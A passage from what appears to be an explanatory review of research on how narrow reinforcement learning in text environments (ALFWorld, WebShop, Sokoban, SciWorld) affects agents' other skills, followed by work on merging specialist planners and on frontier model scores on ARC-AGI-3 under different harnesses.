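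The starting model had acquired nearly all of its WebShop ability in those 20 steps of training, so the agents' large losses in WebShop were of a skill the model had only just learned. The drop in ALFWorld is better evidence that narrow training can damage ability the model already had.

With reinforcement learning alone, the model never began to improve in SciWorld, presumably because it had almost no successes to learn from. Liu and colleagues made a second starting model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded runs. The SciWorld runs came from experts, and the ALFWorld and WebShop runs came from the first starting model. With the second model, they could use all four environments for both training and testing.

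| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model after warm-up | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

With the warm-up, every agent scored lower than the starting model in every environment it had not trained in. The losses ranged from about 2 to 8 points, smaller than the worst losses without the warm-up.

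### Why some environments do less damage

The agent trained in ALFWorld solved 10.0% of SciWorld tasks, while the agent trained on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, solved 13.0%. The ALFWorld agent did worse even though ALFWorld resembles SciWorld, in that both have the agent move between rooms and handle objects through short text commands. The Sokoban agent also did better on WebShop, by 34.0% to 30.5%. Without the warm-up, the two agents had tied on WebShop.

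Liu and colleagues propose that two properties of the training environment explain such differences. One is how much information the agent has to read at each step, which they estimate by counting characters. The other is how much planning a task requires, which they estimate by average episode length, treating every failed episode as lasting the maximum of 50 steps. The table compares these measures with the average points each warmed-up agent lost in the other three environments.

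| Trained on | Average loss elsewhere | Characters per state | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The two environments that least reduced agents' ability elsewhere have both long descriptions and long episodes. WebShop has shorter episodes, and ALFWorld has shorter descriptions. But many other properties could also distinguish these two from WebShop and ALFWorld, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative, not conclusive.

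Both measures are affected by things other than what they are named for. The planning measure is the starting model's average episode length, which depends mainly on how often the model failed, because it failed most tasks. If it succeeded as often in these episodes as in the main tests, its successful Sokoban episodes took only about 7 steps, compared with about 13 in ALFWorld. The planning figure may therefore show only that Sokoban was hard for this model. In the paper's Sokoban example, the list of objects takes up about 400 of the roughly 3,000 characters in the prompt. If the measure of state information counts whole prompts, most of what it counts is rules and instructions that never change.

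### More learned, more lost?

A simpler explanation is that the more an agent learns in its training environment, the more ability it loses elsewhere. The warmed-up agents roughly fit this pattern. The ALFWorld agent gained the most in its training environment, 60.6 points, and lost the most elsewhere, while the SciWorld agent gained the least, 20.2 points, and lost the least.

To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for 300 steps instead of 150, and the SciWorld agent for 240. The Sokoban agent's gain in its training environment rose to 68.4 points, more than the ALFWorld agent's, but it lost an average of 4.7 points in other environments, still less than the ALFWorld agent's 6.7. The SciWorld agent gained 41.8 points in its training environment and lost an average of 4.0 in others, so it gained more than the WebShop agent and lost slightly less.

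The amount an agent learns therefore does not fully determine how much ability it loses elsewhere, but seems to affect it. The extra training increased the average loss from 3.7 to 4.7 points for the Sokoban agent and from 2.2 to 4.0 points for the SciWorld agent. The Sokoban agent's success rate fell to 9.7% in SciWorld, about the same as the ALFWorld agent's, but rose to 36.9% in WebShop.

### Adding irrelevant detail

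If richer descriptions protect other abilities, making them richer should help. In about half of the training episodes, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to what the agent read, without changing the task. In ALFWorld, they mentioned extra objects, such as a dusty jar. In WebShop, they added advertisements and unsuitable products, and in Sokoban, they mentioned unreachable objects outside the room. Adding only a little text had no clear effect, and adding too much made the task hard to learn.

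| Start | Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | With irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | ALFWorld | WebShop | 15.2 | 23.8 |
| No warm-up | ALFWorld | Sokoban | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| No warm-up | WebShop | ALFWorld | 10.8 | 17.8 |
| No warm-up | Sokoban | WebShop | 15.0 | 24.8 |
| Warm-up | ALFWorld | SciWorld | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Warm-up | WebShop | ALFWorld | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| Warm-up | Sokoban | SciWorld | 13.0 | 13.0 |

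These are 7 of the study's 15 comparisons. Success rates rose in 11 of the 15, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 1. In 14, the agent still did worse than the model had before training, so the technique usually reduced the loss but rarely prevented it.

The added detail had little effect on scores in the training environment. The largest drop was 4 points, for the warmed-up agent trained in ALFWorld, and scores rose slightly in four of the six cases.

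Liu and colleagues see these results as evidence that the amount of information itself improves generalisation. But the added text also varied from state to state, which made it harder for the agent to rely on shortcuts in the wording. Comparing it with equally long text that never changed would show whether length or variety made the difference.

### Reasoning before acting

The agents in these experiments wrote out their reasoning before choosing each action. Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents that gave only the action. When trained in ALFWorld without the warm-up, the action-only agent did slightly better there than the reasoning agent (77.0% vs. 73.0%), but its success rate in WebShop was much lower (0.8% vs. 15.2%). Outside the training environment, action-only agents scored lower than reasoning agents in 13 of 17 comparisons.

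Part of this difference may come from the lack of reasoning during the tests rather than from forgetting. The agents that did not reason in training did not reason in the tests either, and a model of this size may do worse on unfamiliar tasks without reasoning even if training has not changed it. Testing the starting model with reasoning turned off would show how much of the difference existed before training.

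The clearest apparent trade-off is in the agents trained on Sokoban after the warm-up.

| Agent | Sokoban | ALFWorld | WebShop | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.1 | 21.9 | 38.3 | 18.0 |
| No reasoning, 150 steps | 74.8 | 9.2 | 25.8 | 7.8 |
| Reasoning, 150 steps | 49.8 | 20.0 | 34.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning, 300 steps | 82.5 | 17.5 | 36.9 | 9.7 |

After 150 steps, the agent without reasoning solves 25 percentage points more of the Sokoban puzzles, while the agent with reasoning does better in the other three environments. The reasoning agent was still improving, and after 300 steps it scores higher in all four environments than the other agent did after 150. This comparison is unequal because the agent without reasoning might also have improved with longer training. Still, reasoning evidently slowed the learning of Sokoban without preventing a high score.

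### What a warm-up protects

The supervised warm-up reduced the loss of the skills it covered. When the agent trained on Sokoban, its WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. When the agent trained in WebShop, its ALFWorld score fell by 15 points without the warm-up and by 5 with it. A small amount of practice seems to have been enough, since only about 4% of the warm-up examples came from WebShop. The ALFWorld and WebShop examples were the model's own runs, including its failures, so the protection did not depend on expert demonstrations.

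The warm-up had the opposite effect on Sokoban, which it did not include. Without the warm-up, the Sokoban score held steady when the agent trained in ALFWorld or WebShop, but with it the score fell from 14.1% to 9.8% and 9.0%, respectively. Liu and colleagues call this an inherent trade-off, but they also recommend making the warm-up as broad as possible. Including Sokoban might have protected that skill too, in which case the trade-off would be unavoidable only for skills left out of the warm-up.

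All these findings come from one small model and four environments, and larger models may forget less, or differently. Some of the differences are only a few points. An earlier study by Huan and others (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that on tasks with a single response, reinforcement learning preserved more ability in other subjects than supervised fine-tuning did.

### Turning specialists into one generalist

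A developer who knows which environments matter can train a specialist for each and then combine what the specialists have learned. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *CODA* with agents that operate four scientific computer programs by looking at the screen.

Each agent has two models. A planner with 32 billion parameters writes the next step, such as opening the "Time" menu, and a smaller executor turns it into an exact mouse or keyboard command. The executor already worked well across programs, so Sun and colleagues trained only the planner. This limits the damage narrow training can do, because the skill of finding and clicking the right button is stored in the executor, whose weights don't change.

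They first trained a separate planner for each program with GRPO. For a given screen, the planner proposes several plans, and the executor turns each into an action. The reward depends on how closely the action matches one from a successful earlier run:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{same type of action}] + r_{\text{dist}}.$$

The first term is 1 if the type of action is right, for example a click rather than typing. The second ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how close the action's details, such as the position of the click, are to the correct ones. A group of openly available models classifies runs as successful or not, so nobody has to label them by hand.

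The four specialists then produced new runs, and the judges selected about 770 of them. Sun and colleagues used these to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original planner. The resulting generalist did better overall than the specialists did, each in its own program. Reinforcement learning on all four programs at once had given worse results.

The robot hand policy that learned from specialists performed much worse than its teachers, but it had less information than they did. The planner in CODA works from the same kind of screenshots as its teachers. It also learned only from runs that the judges had accepted, so it did not have to copy its teachers' mistakes.

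The generalist started from the original planner, so it began with any abilities the specialists had lost during their own training, though it could still lose abilities outside the four programs during fine-tuning. Combining specialists addresses conflicts between known tasks, but it does not by itself protect skills that no specialist practised.

### Frontier models in unfamiliar grid games

The most capable language models of late 2026 can learn unfamiliar grid games as they play. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a collection of such games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent can see which actions are allowed but is not told the rules or the goal. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels of a game combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles, and the organisers have made 25 games public and hold back 110 for testing.

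The score takes account of both the levels completed and the number of actions used. If an agent completes the first k of a game's L levels, using a_l actions on level l where a human baseline uses h_l, the score is

$$\min\left(\frac{k(k+1)}{L(L+1)},\ \frac{2}{L(L+1)}\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,\min\bigl(1.15,\,(h_l/a_l)^2\bigr)\right).$$

Later levels count for more of the score. In a game with six levels, an agent that completes only the first three, as efficiently as the human baseline, scores 6/21, or 29%. An agent that completes all six but uses twice as many actions scores 25%. A low score can therefore mean that the agent is slow rather than unable to work out the game. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), sets a limit of five times the median human number of actions per level. A level completed at that limit earns 4% of its full value.

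Scores rose quickly during 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best tested model scored 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2%.

These scores come from runs with a standard harness. A harness is the program that passes observations to the model and actions back to the game, and the standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also gives results with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The change raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports similar differences in the December results.

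| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the model's launch, so the exact margin over humans is less certain than the scores.

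Earlier models also did far better when they could keep track of what they had learned. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of one game once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. No leading model had got past the first level of that game with the standard harness. Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games this way, with no change to their weights. The scores were higher partly because Fable 5 replayed any game in which Opus 4.8 had scored below 80, and the better result counted.

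These models can thus handle far greater changes than the one-cell shift of a bridge that made the deep learning agents fail in the lava grid. They do so by learning during the game, so their scores measure adaptation rather than success on the first attempt. The scores also don't show whether narrow training would make such a model forget, because they don't show what the model could do before its last stage of training. A direct test would train a copy of one of these models in a single environment and compare its ARC-AGI-3 score with the original's. Both models would need the same harness, since changing the harness alone moved GPT-6 Astra's best score by 37 points.
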